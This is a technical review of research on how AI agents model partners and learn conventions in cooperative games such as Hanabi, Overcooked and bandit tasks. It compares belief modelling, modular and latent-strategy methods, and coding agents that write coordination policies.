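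According to the appendix of *Off-Belief Learning*, each run used 40 processor cores to play 6,400 games in parallel, along with three graphics processors and one or two more for the belief network. Each further level needs a new belief network and a new policy, although training can start from the previous level's weights. Training computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels, but during a game the agent only has to run its policy network.

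Self-play agents trained with the same system averaged 24.27 points without an explicit belief model, compared with 23.92 for the Bayesian Action Decoder. Under the scoring rule used for both, a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero. Agents can therefore score highly with a familiar partner without calculating beliefs explicitly.

Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning also can't learn about their partner during play, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In the signalling game, a level-1 Bob would treat every signal from Alice as random and bail out in all 16 rounds, however consistently she used her code. Alice would then have no reason to prefer one signal to another, so a level-2 Bob would learn nothing from her either. Every level scores 0, whereas the Bob who updated his beliefs over 24 codes averaged about 13.

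### Hypotheses in words

Somebody still has to supply the list of goals for amortised inference or the reference policy for Off-Belief Learning. A language model can instead suggest a few hypotheses after seeing what the partner does. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had GPT-4 describe another player's strategy in words, such as "always plays rock". The program then uses each description to predict the player's next move and keeps a score V for it:

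V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The program accepts a hypothesis when its score reaches 0.7. Raising the score from 0 to this threshold takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring it to 0.76. One mistake then lowers it to 0.23. The score is only a rough substitute for a posterior probability, but it gives recent evidence more weight, so the program can follow a partner who changes strategy.

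Until a hypothesis passes the threshold, each use of this part of the program takes eight calls to the language model, five of them to test old hypotheses. After that, each use takes two calls. Keeping more than three old hypotheses helped little, and keeping more than five sometimes made the results worse.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games. In a cooking game with a divided kitchen, it earned more than every rival in every scenario, including programs trained for at least a billion steps. Its advantage was clearest with competent partners. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it averaged more than 10 points in every scenario, and did worse without the step that scores hypotheses. However, a conventionally trained program earned more overall in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because it moved around the map more efficiently.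 GPT-4 was obsolete by 2026, and each average came from only five games.

AutoToM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stays closer to inverse planning. A language model suggests what the partner might believe and want, and the program uses Bayesian inverse planning to find the partner's most likely action. People don't have to write the hypotheses by hand, but the program still has to evaluate each one.

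### Hypotheses as code

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes the planner as well. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that would have produced the partner's observed actions, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, allowing for occasional slips, as the careful Bob did with Alice's code. ROTE combines the predictions of the most probable programs to forecast the partner's next action.

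In effect, ROTE is HBA with a list of types that the language model writes as programs during the game. It can represent habits that inverse planning would misclassify as goals, such as always walking clockwise round the kitchen. Once a program is written, running it takes little compute, and the agent can reuse it in a different room.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE with a 16-billion-parameter language model in a construction grid and a household robot simulator. Its predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of competing methods, which included AutoToM, a network trained to imitate the partner, and a language model that predicted actions directly. ROTE also predicted people's moves in the grid about as well as other people did. The simulated agents in the grid were themselves ten small programs, which favoured ROTE, but those in the household simulator were language models.

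These tests measured prediction, and no agent had to use the forecasts to cooperate. ROTE also assumes the partner follows a fixed script, apart from occasional noise. It may fail when the partner adapts to the agent, which is when nested models are most useful.

### Hypotheses as latent tokens

A description in words tends to commit the agent to one guess about its partner. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue that latent tokens, which are lists of numbers inside a language model, can represent several possibilities at once. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to produce ten latent tokens before it reasons about its own action.

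The training signal comes from the partner's real reasoning. Two copies of the model play together, and one of them, the partner, writes out its thoughts. The training program records the partner's internal numbers at ten points in this text and adjusts the other copy to produce similar numbers from its own view of the game, without access to the partner's thoughts. The program doesn't reward winning. In later games, the trained copy relies on its own ten tokens instead of its partner's reasoning.

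The table compares this with simpler approaches. The last column shows how often the agent correctly identified, from six options, what its Overcooked partner believed the agent was trying to do.

| Agent | Overcooked score | Hanabi score | Negotiations ending in a deal | Partner's belief identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 8.9 | 62% | 41.7% |
| Prompted to think about the partner | 96.4 | 9.6 | 68% | 40.0% |
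| Trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 10.6 | 64% | 46.7% |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 11.3 | 71% | 52.3% |

An agent given its partner's actual plans scored 117.7 in Overcooked, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the possible improvement. ToM2Vec also scored 17.3 points more on average than the untrained model with GPT-5.4 as its partner, although it had trained only with a copy of itself. The gain was about 8 points with Gemma-4, a weaker partner.

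The Hanabi score is less than half that of specialised agents, and ToM2Vec was still wrong about its partner's belief almost half the time. The tokens also predicted the partner's reasoning less well when Sivakumaran and colleagues altered the partner's situation. This suggests that the tokens carry information about the particular partner, but not that they represent several hypotheses at once.

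### Effects on storage, computation and observations

The methods reduce different parts of the cost of belief modelling.

| Method | Hypotheses to store | Computation per decision | Observations of the partner needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | A short summary replaces the list | One run of the networks | Fewer, if the partner resembles those in training |
| Amortised nested inference | A small sample from the list | Planning for the sample only | About the same as exact inference |
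| Bayesian Action Decoder | Separate probabilities for each card | No nested models, but thousands of sampled hands | None, because the agent already knows the partner's policy |
| Off-Belief Learning | No list of partners | One run of the policy network | None, but the agent can't learn about the partner |
| Hypothetical Minds | A few descriptions | Several language-model calls, fewer once a hypothesis works | Fewer, if the language model suggests a good strategy early |
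| ROTE | A few programs | Little, once the language model has written the programs | Fewer, if the partner follows a familiar routine |
| ToM2Vec | Ten latent tokens | Ten extra steps of the language model | Not measured |

Storage and computation are easier to reduce than the need for observations. If the 24 codes Alice might use are equally likely, Bob needs to see her signals for three different numbers, whatever method he uses. Training on other partners helps only if some codes are more common than others, but it can mislead him if Alice comes from a population with different habits.

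## Learning separate representations of rules and conventions

Most of the approximations in the previous section still infer something about the partner's strategy, goals or beliefs. Shih and colleagues propose an agent that has less to learn about each new partner. It plays one task with many partners and learns which actions can work in that task, so with a new partner it only has to find out which of those actions the partner expects. Similarly, a basketball player who joins a new team already knows how to dribble and shoot, and only has to learn what the new teammates' hand signals mean.

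### Conventions as a way of breaking ties

The method rests on a simple model of how partners behave. Both players see the state s and receive the same reward. Write a for the agent's action, b for the partner's, and Q(s, a, b) for the total reward if they take those actions and then play as well as possible. If the agent makes the best reply, the value of the partner's action b is

Q_s(b) = maxₐ Q(s, a, b)

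A partner's convention, ρ, is a function that takes the state and the values of all the partner's actions, and returns one action:

b = ρ(s, Q_s)

When one action is much better than the others, almost every sensible partner takes it, so the behaviour is rule-dependent. When several actions are equally good, ρ breaks the tie. Under the model, if a new task has different rewards but leaves the values in some state unchanged, the partner acts in that state as before, so the convention should carry over.

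Shih and colleagues add an assumption that matters later: a partner's choice in one state is independent of its choices in all the others.

Their running example is a contextual bandit, a game in which the players see a context and each pull a lever, or arm. It has two contexts and four arms. The players score 1 point each time they pull the same arm, provided that arm earns a point in the current context. In context A only arm 1 scores, so every partner should pull it. In context B arms 2 and 4 both score, so a pair needs a convention for which one to pull.

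### The task module and the partner modules

The agent's policy combines two kinds of small neural network. The task module takes the state and produces a probability for each action, g(a | s), together with a list of numbers, z, that summarises the state. Each partner i has its own partner module, which takes z and produces another set of probabilities, hᵢ(a | z). The agent's policy with partner i is proportional to the product of the two:

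πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z) ÷ Zᵢ

Zᵢ rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The table shows how this might work in context B with a partner who usually pulls arm 2.

| Arm | Task module | Partner module | Product | Agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.3920 | 0.887 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.0490 | 0.111 |

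In context A, the task module might give arm 1 a probability of 0.97 and the other arms 0.01 each. Even if the partner module kept the same strong preference for arm 2, the agent would pull arm 1 about 84% of the time.

Training for reward alone would not produce this division of labour. The task module could give every arm a probability of 1/4 and leave the partner modules to learn everything else. The agent would score just as well with its training partners, but it would have nothing useful to keep when it met somebody new. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any difference between the task module's probabilities and the agent's average policy over its n training partners:

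D(s) = Σₐ | g(a | s) − (1/n) × Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |

Suppose there are four training partners. All of them pull arm 1 in context A, but in context B two pull arm 2 and two pull arm 4. Once the agent has learned to match each partner, its policy averaged over the partners puts probability 1 on arm 1 in context A, and 1/2 on each of arms 2 and 4 in context B. This average of the agent's best responses is called the marginal best response. A task module that reproduces it incurs no penalty, while one that gives every arm probability 1/4 incurs a penalty of 1.5 in context A and 1 in context B.

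Training goes as follows.

1. Create one task module, and one partner module for each training partner.
2. Play some rounds with the first partner, using the task module and that partner's module.
3. Adjust the networks to make actions that led to high rewards more likely, and to reduce λ times the average penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.
4. Do the same with each of the other partners, then start again with the first.

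### A new partner, and a new task

When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task module, starts a fresh partner module and continues training both. A fresh partner module treats all the arms roughly alike, so the agent begins with the marginal best response. It pulls arm 1 in context A and scores 1. In context B it pulls arm 2 or arm 4 at random and scores 1/2 on average. An agent that knew nothing would average 1/4 in each context. The agent then only has to learn which arm this partner uses in context B.

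To learn a new task, the agent reverses the procedure. Suppose it has partner modules for eight partners, and the task changes so that only arm 3 gives a reward in context A. The agent freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module while playing with four of the partners. Context B has not changed, so the old z still leads to the right arm with each of them, and the task module does not need to change it. The agent can then combine the retrained task module with the other four partner modules and play the new task with those partners without practice.

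This last step is not guaranteed to work, because retraining could change z in a way that happens to suit the first four partner modules but not the others.

### Why the average is enough in a single state

Shih and colleagues give a theoretical reason for storing the average. They show in Lemma 1 that, for a deterministic agent, the marginal best response is a sufficient statistic of the distribution of best responses across partners. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information relevant to a question.

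The proof is short. Let f(a | s, b) be the probability that the agent takes action a as its best reply to the partner's action b. Averaging over partners gives

p(a) = E_ρ[ f(a | s, ρ(s, Q_s)) ]

If the agent is deterministic, it has exactly one reply to each action, so f is always 0 or 1 and its average is the fraction of cases in which it equals 1. So p(a) is the probability that a is the best reply to a randomly chosen new partner. If the task module gives arm 2 a probability of 1/2 in context B, arm 2 is the best reply to half of all partners in that context.

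This link doesn't hold when the agent chooses at random. Suppose in some context C arms 2 and 4 both reward the agent regardless of what its partner does, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between them. The average is again 1/2 for each arm, but now the same coin toss works with every partner. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent has anything to learn about its partner.

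The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions. It covers one state at a time, so it extends to whole policies only if choices in different states are independent. It also describes the average over all possible partners, but the agent trains with only a few. With four training partners who choose at random between arms 2 and 4, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four choose the same arm. The task module would then encode a convention as a rule, and the agent would be slow to adapt to a new partner who used the other arm. With ten training partners, the chance falls to 1 in 512. But adding partners doesn't help if the whole population shares the convention, as with driving on the right.

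### Do people carry conventions to a new task?

The procedure for new tasks works only if partners keep their conventions when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested whether people do this. Their 23 pairs of participants played the bandit game online from separate rooms, with five tries at each of three contexts. Partners saw each other's choices after every try but could not otherwise communicate. The pairs then played a test task with three new contexts. The table shows how many pairs chose the same paying arm on their first try.

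| Context | Training task | Test task |
|---|---|---|
| A: one paying arm, which changed between tasks | 22 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| B: two paying arms, a different pair in each task | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| C: two paying arms, the same in both tasks | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

In context C, people evidently reused what they had agreed on. By the end of training, 22 pairs had settled on an arm, and in 21 of those pairs both partners pulled it again on the first try of the test. General practice at coordinating doesn't explain this, because it should have helped in context B too. But the second task immediately followed the first, so the study doesn't show how long such conventions last.

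### Experiments with artificial partners

Shih and colleagues compared their agent with three others:

- **Shared policy:** one network learns to play with all the training partners.
- **Unregularised modular policy:** each partner has its own module, but nothing makes the task module match the average best response.
- **First-Order MAML:** this is a meta-learning method, which looks for starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to adapt to any partner.

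Some of the partners followed conventions that the researchers had written by hand, and others came from self-play.

| Task | Training partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 4 hand-designed or 10 from self-play | 4 hand-designed or 10 from self-play |
| Block placing | 3 hand-designed or 6 from self-play | 6 hand-designed or 6 from self-play |
| One-colour Hanabi | 4 from self-play | 4 from self-play |

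The bandit task had four contexts and eight arms. Between one and four of the contexts had two rewarded arms. In the block-placing game, two players had six turns to put a red block and a blue block in the right cells of a 2 × 2 grid, and earned 10 points for each correct block. Only the player with the red block saw the goal, so that player had to signal where the blue block belonged.

The Stanford AI Lab describes a pair of players in which the red player signals the blue block's target by first placing the red block horizontally opposite it. To signal "top left", the red player starts in the top right corner, and later moves the red block to its own target. The opening signal is a convention, while the later move depends on the game's rules.

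The Hanabi game had one colour, five ranks and two cards per hand, for a maximum score of 5. With only one colour, a colour hint points out every card in the partner's hand and so conveys no literal information, which means players can use it as a code.

The agent with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners, and it also did best when the bandit partners imitated choices from the human study. In the bandit and block-placing games, a λ of 0.5 brought the task module closest to the average the researchers calculated from the rules. Even with λ = 0, the task module was closer to this average than the shared policy and MAML were, so the architecture alone produced some separation. A shorter z made no clear difference.

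The agent with the penalty also beat the unregularised modular policy when it played a new task with old partners. In the bandit, the new task changed which arm was rewarded in contexts that had only one rewarded arm. In the block-placing game, the new task required the red block to go in a cell that the goal left empty. Shih and colleagues left Hanabi out of this test because they had no simple way to change its rules and keep its conventions intact.

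### The missing comparison

These results show that separating rules from conventions helps a neural network that learns by trial and reward. Shih and colleagues motivate the method by saying that belief modelling quickly becomes intractable, but none of their three baselines models beliefs.

Belief modelling would have been easy in the bandit. Each of the four contexts has two rewarded arms, so a hand-designed partner can have only 2⁴ = 16 conventions. Under the independence assumption, the agent can keep a separate belief for each context instead of listing all 16. Once it knows which arms are rewarded, it guesses the first time each context comes up, sees what the partner does and is right from then on. It loses half a point per context on average, or 2 points in all. If contexts come up at random, it needs about eight tries to see all four, compared with the batches of 16 tries used to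 train the modular agent.

The hand-designed partners in the block-placing game are also easy to list. Each interprets the red block's opening position according to a fixed permutation of the four cells, and there are only 24 permutations, as many as there are codes in the signalling game. The self-play partners and those in the small Hanabi game are harder to list, because a complete policy there covers many more situations. HBA could still have used a short list of types, such as the training partners. The experiments therefore don't show whether the modular agent would do better than a belief modeller, or need less computation.

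A model can also separate what is shared from what is particular to one partner without giving up beliefs. For example, Hawkins and colleagues' hierarchical model of language represents beliefs about the community's usage separately from beliefs about each partner's. However, its upper level represents widespread conventions rather than the requirements of a task. Comparing such a model with the modular agent on the same game would have directly tested the claim about computational demands.

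### What the averages leave out

In the signalling game, if Bob knows Alice's code, his best response is to guess the number she means. Across all 24 codes, each signal stands for each number equally often. The marginal best response is therefore to guess 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probability 1/4 each, whatever the signal.

The averages would be the same if each signal's meaning were drawn separately, so that two signals could mean the same number. But once Bob has learned three signals, he can work out the fourth only if Alice uses a different action for each number. If the meanings are independent, he still has only a 1 in 4 chance of guessing it. A Bob who treats each signal separately has to see all four before he can use them all, and he averages about 12 points over 16 rounds, compared with about 13 for a Bob who tracks whole codes.

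The separate beliefs described in the section on the complexity of the partner's policy avoided this loss because Bob stored them by number rather than by signal. The task module instead stores an average reply for each signal Bob sees, so he has nothing from which to work out the link.

One point in 16 rounds is a small loss, but it grows when a partner follows the same habit in many contexts. Suppose the partner always pulls the lower-numbered paying arm or always pulls the higher-numbered one. An agent that knows this needs to see only one choice to predict the rest, while an agent that assumes the contexts are independent has to learn each one separately.

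People in the bandit study behaved somewhat like this. Twenty-two pairs had settled in both of the training contexts that had two paying arms, and the table shows where those pairs ended up.

| | Lower arm in context C | Higher arm in context C |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower arm in context B** | 16 | 0 |
| **Higher arm in context B** | 2 | 4 |

Of the 22 pairs, 20 made the same kind of choice in both contexts. If the two choices had been independent, with the same overall preferences, about 14 would have done so. In the test task, where context B had two different paying arms, 19 of these 22 pairs ended up with the arm in the same relative position as before.

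The model in *Salience as an emergent property* (Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui, 2012) would explain this pattern. In it, people facing a new problem choose actions that resemble ones that worked in similar problems, which favours conventions based on similarities that people notice reliably. In Shih and colleagues' model, by contrast, conventions carry over only where the values of the actions are unchanged. This assumption fits the first tries better. In the new context B, both partners chose the lower arm on their first try in only 3 of the 16 pairs that had always used it in training.

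Conventions in full-sized Hanabi also depend on each other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures conventions without training any modules. For every card a player puts down, it calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and then subtracts the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for agents trained to read hints literally, 21.7 points for the fifth level of Off-Belief Learning, and 26.2 points for experienced human players. A partner who gives hints about playable cards also increases the difference, so it isn't a pure measure of convention. But because the baseline comes from the rules, a convention that every player shares can't be mistaken for a rule, as it can be in the task module's average.

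Fukushima and Puphal then prevented agents from making the plays that relied most on conventions. Blocking these plays in one kind of situation lowered the score only slightly more than blocking equally common plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking them in several kinds of situation together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when the losses from blocking each kind separately were added up. An agent that learned each situation's convention in isolation would miss these connections between situations.

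### Averaging best responses is not the same as being careful

The Stanford AI Lab says the agent should follow the average when it doesn't know which partner it has. That is right in the bandit when partners divide evenly between two arms. But if 70% of partners use arm 2 and 30% use arm 4, an agent that follows the average matches a new partner 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always pulls arm 2 matches 70% of the time.

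The difference is larger when the task has a safe option. Bob never needs to bail out with an Alice whose code he knows, so bailing out has probability 0 in the marginal best response. If Bob starts from this average, he guesses at random and loses half a point per round until he learns something, whereas if he keeps beliefs about Alice's code, he bails out and loses nothing.

The game with the cat, the dog and the light is similar. If Alice's partner understands one of the two light codes, her best response is to use that code and earn 10. Averaged over partners, her best responses are split evenly between the two codes and never include removing the wall. If she played this mixture with a stranger, she would earn 0 on average, whereas removing the wall would guarantee 5.

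More training with the new partner can correct these mistakes, but some will take longer because the agent's policy multiplies the task module's probabilities by the partner module's. In the block-placing game, the three hand-designed training partners call for at most three of the four opening positions for any given target. A new partner with a random permutation will need the fourth at least a quarter of the time. If the task module gives that position a probability of 0.001 and the others about 0.333 each, the partner module has to favour it by more than 333 to 1 before it becomes the agent's most likely choice. This may be one reason to retrain the task module as well as the partner module.

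### A low-rank model of partners

A year later, *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (Shih, Ermon and Sadigh, 2022), by three of the same researchers, introduced a method that uses the connections between states. It describes each partner by a short list of r numbers. For each state, a network produces a table with r rows and one column per action. Multiplying the list by the table gives a score for every action, which the program turns into probabilities. With a new partner, the agent keeps the network for states and adjusts only the part that produces the partner's r numbers, so every observed action changes its predictions in all the other states.

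They first checked whether real policies have this structure, using a bandit with 1,000 states and 10 arms. They trained 16 partners by self-play, each from a different random start. When each partner was described by three numbers, the error in reproducing the partners' policies was 37.9. With four numbers it fell to 22.1, and using more did not clearly reduce it further. So these partners' choices across the 1,000 states were far from independent. But all 16 came from the same training program, and a more varied group might need more numbers.

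The modular policy was now one of the baselines. In this study all the agents learned by imitating recorded games, without seeing any rewards. The table shows their average rewards with new partners before and after adapting.

| Agent | Moving a particle together | Overcooked with imitations of human players |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 297 → 303 | 21 → 24 |
| Modular | 290 → 300 | 17 → 19 |
| Meta-learning | 272 → 275 | 7 → 9 |

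In the particle task, the low-rank agent's final lead over the modular agent was smaller than the margin of error. Its lead in Overcooked was larger. In a further test, 50 people played Overcooked twice with each type of agent, in 40-second games. The low-rank agent averaged 26 points in the second game, significantly more than any other agent, and the modular agent stayed below 20.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of dropping the independence assumption, because the agents also differed in architecture. They also had only a few recorded pairs to learn from, which favours a method with fewer parameters. Still, the low-rank agent learns what kind of partner it has, which brings back some of the partner modelling that the earlier work was meant to avoid.

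### Knowing who the partner is

The modular agent also has to identify its partner to use the right module. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a cooking robot that can identify whether it is working with the same person as before. This assumption is reasonable for a household robot but not for a car at a junction, which meets each driver once. If a familiar partner changes conventions, the agent has to detect the change and retrain the module.

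The stored modules are of limited help in recognising a partner, because each one contains the agent's replies to that partner rather than predictions of what the partner will do. In the bandit task, the best reply is the same as the partner's action, since both pull the same arm. In Overcooked they can differ, as when the best reply to a cook who fetches an onion is to fetch a dish. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) does predict its partner's actions, and uses these predictions to work out during play which of several known strategies the partner is following.

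Retraining for each partner may also be unreliable. In Overcooked experiments, *CooT* (2025) found that large adjustments to a trained policy sharply lowered its scores, while very small ones helped only slightly. Adjusting only the part that chooses actions often worked worse than adjusting the whole network. The policies had not been trained with separate modules, so these results give reason for caution about the approach but do not test it directly.

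Shih and colleagues could answer several of these objections. Their theory assumes independence, but a partner module uses the same weights in every state, so training in one state can still affect the others. Their tasks were small enough to check against known answers, but the argument for the method depends on larger tasks. The agent runs each of two networks once to choose an action, however many conventions its partner might have, and it stores one more module for each new partner.

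An agent could also use the task module to reduce the computation that belief modelling needs. In the bandit with four contexts and eight arms, a partner who always repeats its choice in each context could be following any of 8⁴ = 4,096 policies. If a trained task module rules out all but two arms per context, only 2⁴ = 16 remain. The agent could update its beliefs over those 16 by Bayes' rule, which would let it learn from a single observation and choose a safe action while still unsure.

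## Conventions as latent codes, shared text and programs

An agent that updates its beliefs over a small set of conventions still needs somebody to supply the set. TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, learns one from recorded games. It summarises how each partner tends to play in a latent code, a short list of numbers, and doesn't represent the partner's goals or beliefs.

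### Learning a list of strategies from recorded games

The designers recorded games of Overcooked between many different trained agents. The program then learns in three steps.

1. An encoder network compresses a stretch of one player's actions into a code, z. A decoder network takes z and the current view of the kitchen, and predicts that player's next few actions. Training the two together makes z capture the habits that distinguish one player from another.
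2. A clustering program sorts the codes into groups of similar players, and each group counts as one strategy.
3. The agent practises with simulated partners. For each game, the program picks a group and lets the decoder choose the partner's actions. The agent knows which group it is playing with.

The agent's policy with a partner from group c is

π(a | o, c) ∝ exp(l(a, o) + b_c(a))

Here l(a, o) is a network's score for action a given the observation o, and b_c(a) is a learned bonus or penalty for that action with partners from group c. The exponential of a sum is a product, so this policy multiplies a shared term by a partner-specific one, like the task and partner modules of the previous section. However, the partner-specific term is the same in every situation.

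With a new partner, the agent has to find out which group fits. It could feed the partner's actions to the encoder, but the encoder can be unreliable with people, who play differently from the agents in the recordings. TALENTS instead checks which group's decoder best predicts what the partner does. It keeps a weight w_c for each of the K groups and updates it after every action b:

w_c ← w_c × p(b | o, z_c)^η ÷ Z

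w_c ← (1 − α) × w_c + α ÷ K

With η = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule, so TALENTS is a belief modeller with a short, learned list of types. The second line returns a little weight to every group in case the partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two groups, and each action typical of one group has probability 0.8 under that group and 0.2 under the other. A partner takes 20 actions typical of the first group and then switches. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent needs 21 actions typical of the second group to favour that group, but with α = 0.1 it needs two.

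With unfamiliar simulated partners, TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens. In the open kitchen it scored 842, against 574 for GAMMA, a method that generates partners from latent codes without grouping them, and 470 for an agent trained directly with the original partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it only narrowly beat the directly trained agent, by 648 to 640. In a kitchen that forces a strict division of labour, it scored 57 while another method scored 79, probably because many of the generated partners cooked so badly that the agent rarely earned a reward in training. In an online study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either alternative.

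With this method, the agent also provably predicts its partner's actions nearly as well as if it had known the best-fitting sequence of groups in advance. This guarantee does not extend to the reward the team earns.

### Training against deliberately different conventions

A list learned from recordings can contain only the conventions that occur in them, and self-play often finds the same few. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore train conventions one at a time. Each new pair is rewarded for playing well together and penalized for playing well with the most compatible earlier convention. Rewarding different actions would not work, because two cooks can take different routes to the onions and still coordinate perfectly.

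The penalty can unintentionally lead a pair to learn a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place. If the partner doesn't pick up the plate, the player treats the partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. The two conventions then look incompatible even if they divide the work in the same way.

Sarkar and colleagues prevent this by starting some practice games with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment, the pair then begins playing together for the ordinary reward. An agent can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that its partner is a stranger, so it loses points if it responds with sabotage.

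The test was a game where two players move along a line of five positions and try to land on the same one. Without the mixed games, a player deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games with a stranger. With a moderate weight on the mixed games, nobody did. With twice that weight, the new pair repeated the first convention in 24% of games.

In Overcooked, one agent learned to imitate eight conventions found in this way, and 25 people played with it. It averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. But nobody followed any convention perfectly, and fewer than half of the situations the agent met clearly belonged to one of the eight. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice in a wider range of situations.

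In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create variety more simply, by penalising training partners for entering certain states. In one of their games, four agents must reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Their method scored 957 in cross-play, while five earlier methods scored between 77 and 236.

### Learning when to lead

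The training partners in these methods don't switch to a better convention when the agent proposes one, so the agents mostly learn to follow, even though leading would sometimes be better. Suppose meeting at Fabio's is now worth 2 and meeting at Luigi's is still worth 1, but B keeps going to Luigi's. A could try Fabio's for two evenings to see whether B comes along on the second. If B does, A has lost one evening and gets 2 on every later evening. If B doesn't, A has lost two evenings and goes back to Luigi's. With N evenings left, the attempt raises A's expected total if the probability that B will follow is above 2/N, which is 10% for 20 evenings and 50% for four.

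Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent to make such attempts, using three levels of players.

- **Level 0** players learn by self-play, and each has one fixed convention. A program pairs them all with each other and sorts them into conventions according to who scores well with whom.
- **Level 1** players are followers. Each trains with partners from only some of the conventions, so one might be able to adapt to two conventions and another to three.
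- **Level 2** is the final agent. It trains with players from both lower levels, and has to infer from their behaviour what each one can do.

In an earlier version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues compare the problem to two strangers trying several languages before settling on the one in which they understand each other best.

The table shows results from three games in which every convention had a different value. Scores are percentages of the game's maximum, which many partners could not reach. "Best rival" is the highest score among seven versions of earlier methods.

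| Game | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Followers: best rival | Followers: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same one of eight actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meet at one of six landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Build an object in one of five ways | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the building game, the rivals and their partners often waited for each other to commit to a method, and neither did. ConventionPlay was better at breaking this deadlock.

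Probing takes time when the partner can't adapt. With a partner who always chose the least valuable of the eight actions, most rivals adapted within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss with fixed partners of 0 to 5%, but it was larger in a version of the building game with less varied rewards, where ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best rival 81.3. The games had at most eight conventions, the designers told the program how many to look for, and all the partners were simulated.

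### Policies written by language models

The agents described so far store conventions as numbers in a network, which people can't easily read or edit. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had coding agents write complete policies as code. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs.

1. It received the rules of a game and instructions to write a policy that would score well with independently written partners. It had no access to the internet or the game's source code.
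2. It wrote a policy, tested it in self-play, and used the results to revise it. It had two hours for this.
3. It submitted the version it judged most likely to work with strangers, which did not have to be the one with the best self-play score.

The finished program then played without further help from the language model. Each model wrote six programs for each game, each from differently worded instructions. Chirra and colleagues paired these programs with each other to measure cross-play.

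The study used six kitchens from Overcooked V2, in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. A correct delivery still earns 20 points, but a wrong one now loses 20. In the two demonstration kitchens, the informed cook can show the partner what to make by putting the first ingredient in a shared pot. In the two button kitchens, either cook can display the recipe, losing 5 points each time. The last two kitchens have neither option, so the cooks have to agree during play on what an arbitrary signal means, using delivery results as feedback.

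| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration kitchen, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration kitchen, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Button kitchen, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Button kitchen, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Convention formed during play, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Convention formed during play, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards, with memory aid | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
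| Yōkai, 9 cards, without memory aid | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yōkai, 16 cards, with memory aid | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

These are all cross-play scores. In Overcooked, the largest improvements over earlier methods were in the kitchens where a convention has to form during play. Ordinary self-play agents averaged −81 in the simple version, less than they would have scored by standing still. In Yōkai without the memory aid, both models also beat the human average of 5.7.

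The results depend on a strong model. In the simple kitchen without a button or demonstration, programs by the older GPT-5.5 scored 127 in self-play but only 33 in cross-play. Being able to test and revise programs also raised the average cross-play score in 25 of 30 comparisons with programs written in one go. But even GPT-6 Astra's unrevised programs beat the strongest conventionally trained agents in nine of ten games. By contrast, Hayler and colleagues found that older models failed in the game with the cat, the dog and the light.

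When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, the stronger models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

### Small belief models inside the programs

Several of the coding agents' programs do something close to modelling their partners' beliefs, although nobody told the agents to do this. In the wide kitchen where a convention must form during play, one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs keeps a weight for each of 17 possible explanations of the informed cook's behaviour. For example, standing on the left might mean the first recipe or the second, the direction the cook faces might matter more, or the behaviour might mean nothing. After each delivery, the program raises the weights of the explanations that fit.

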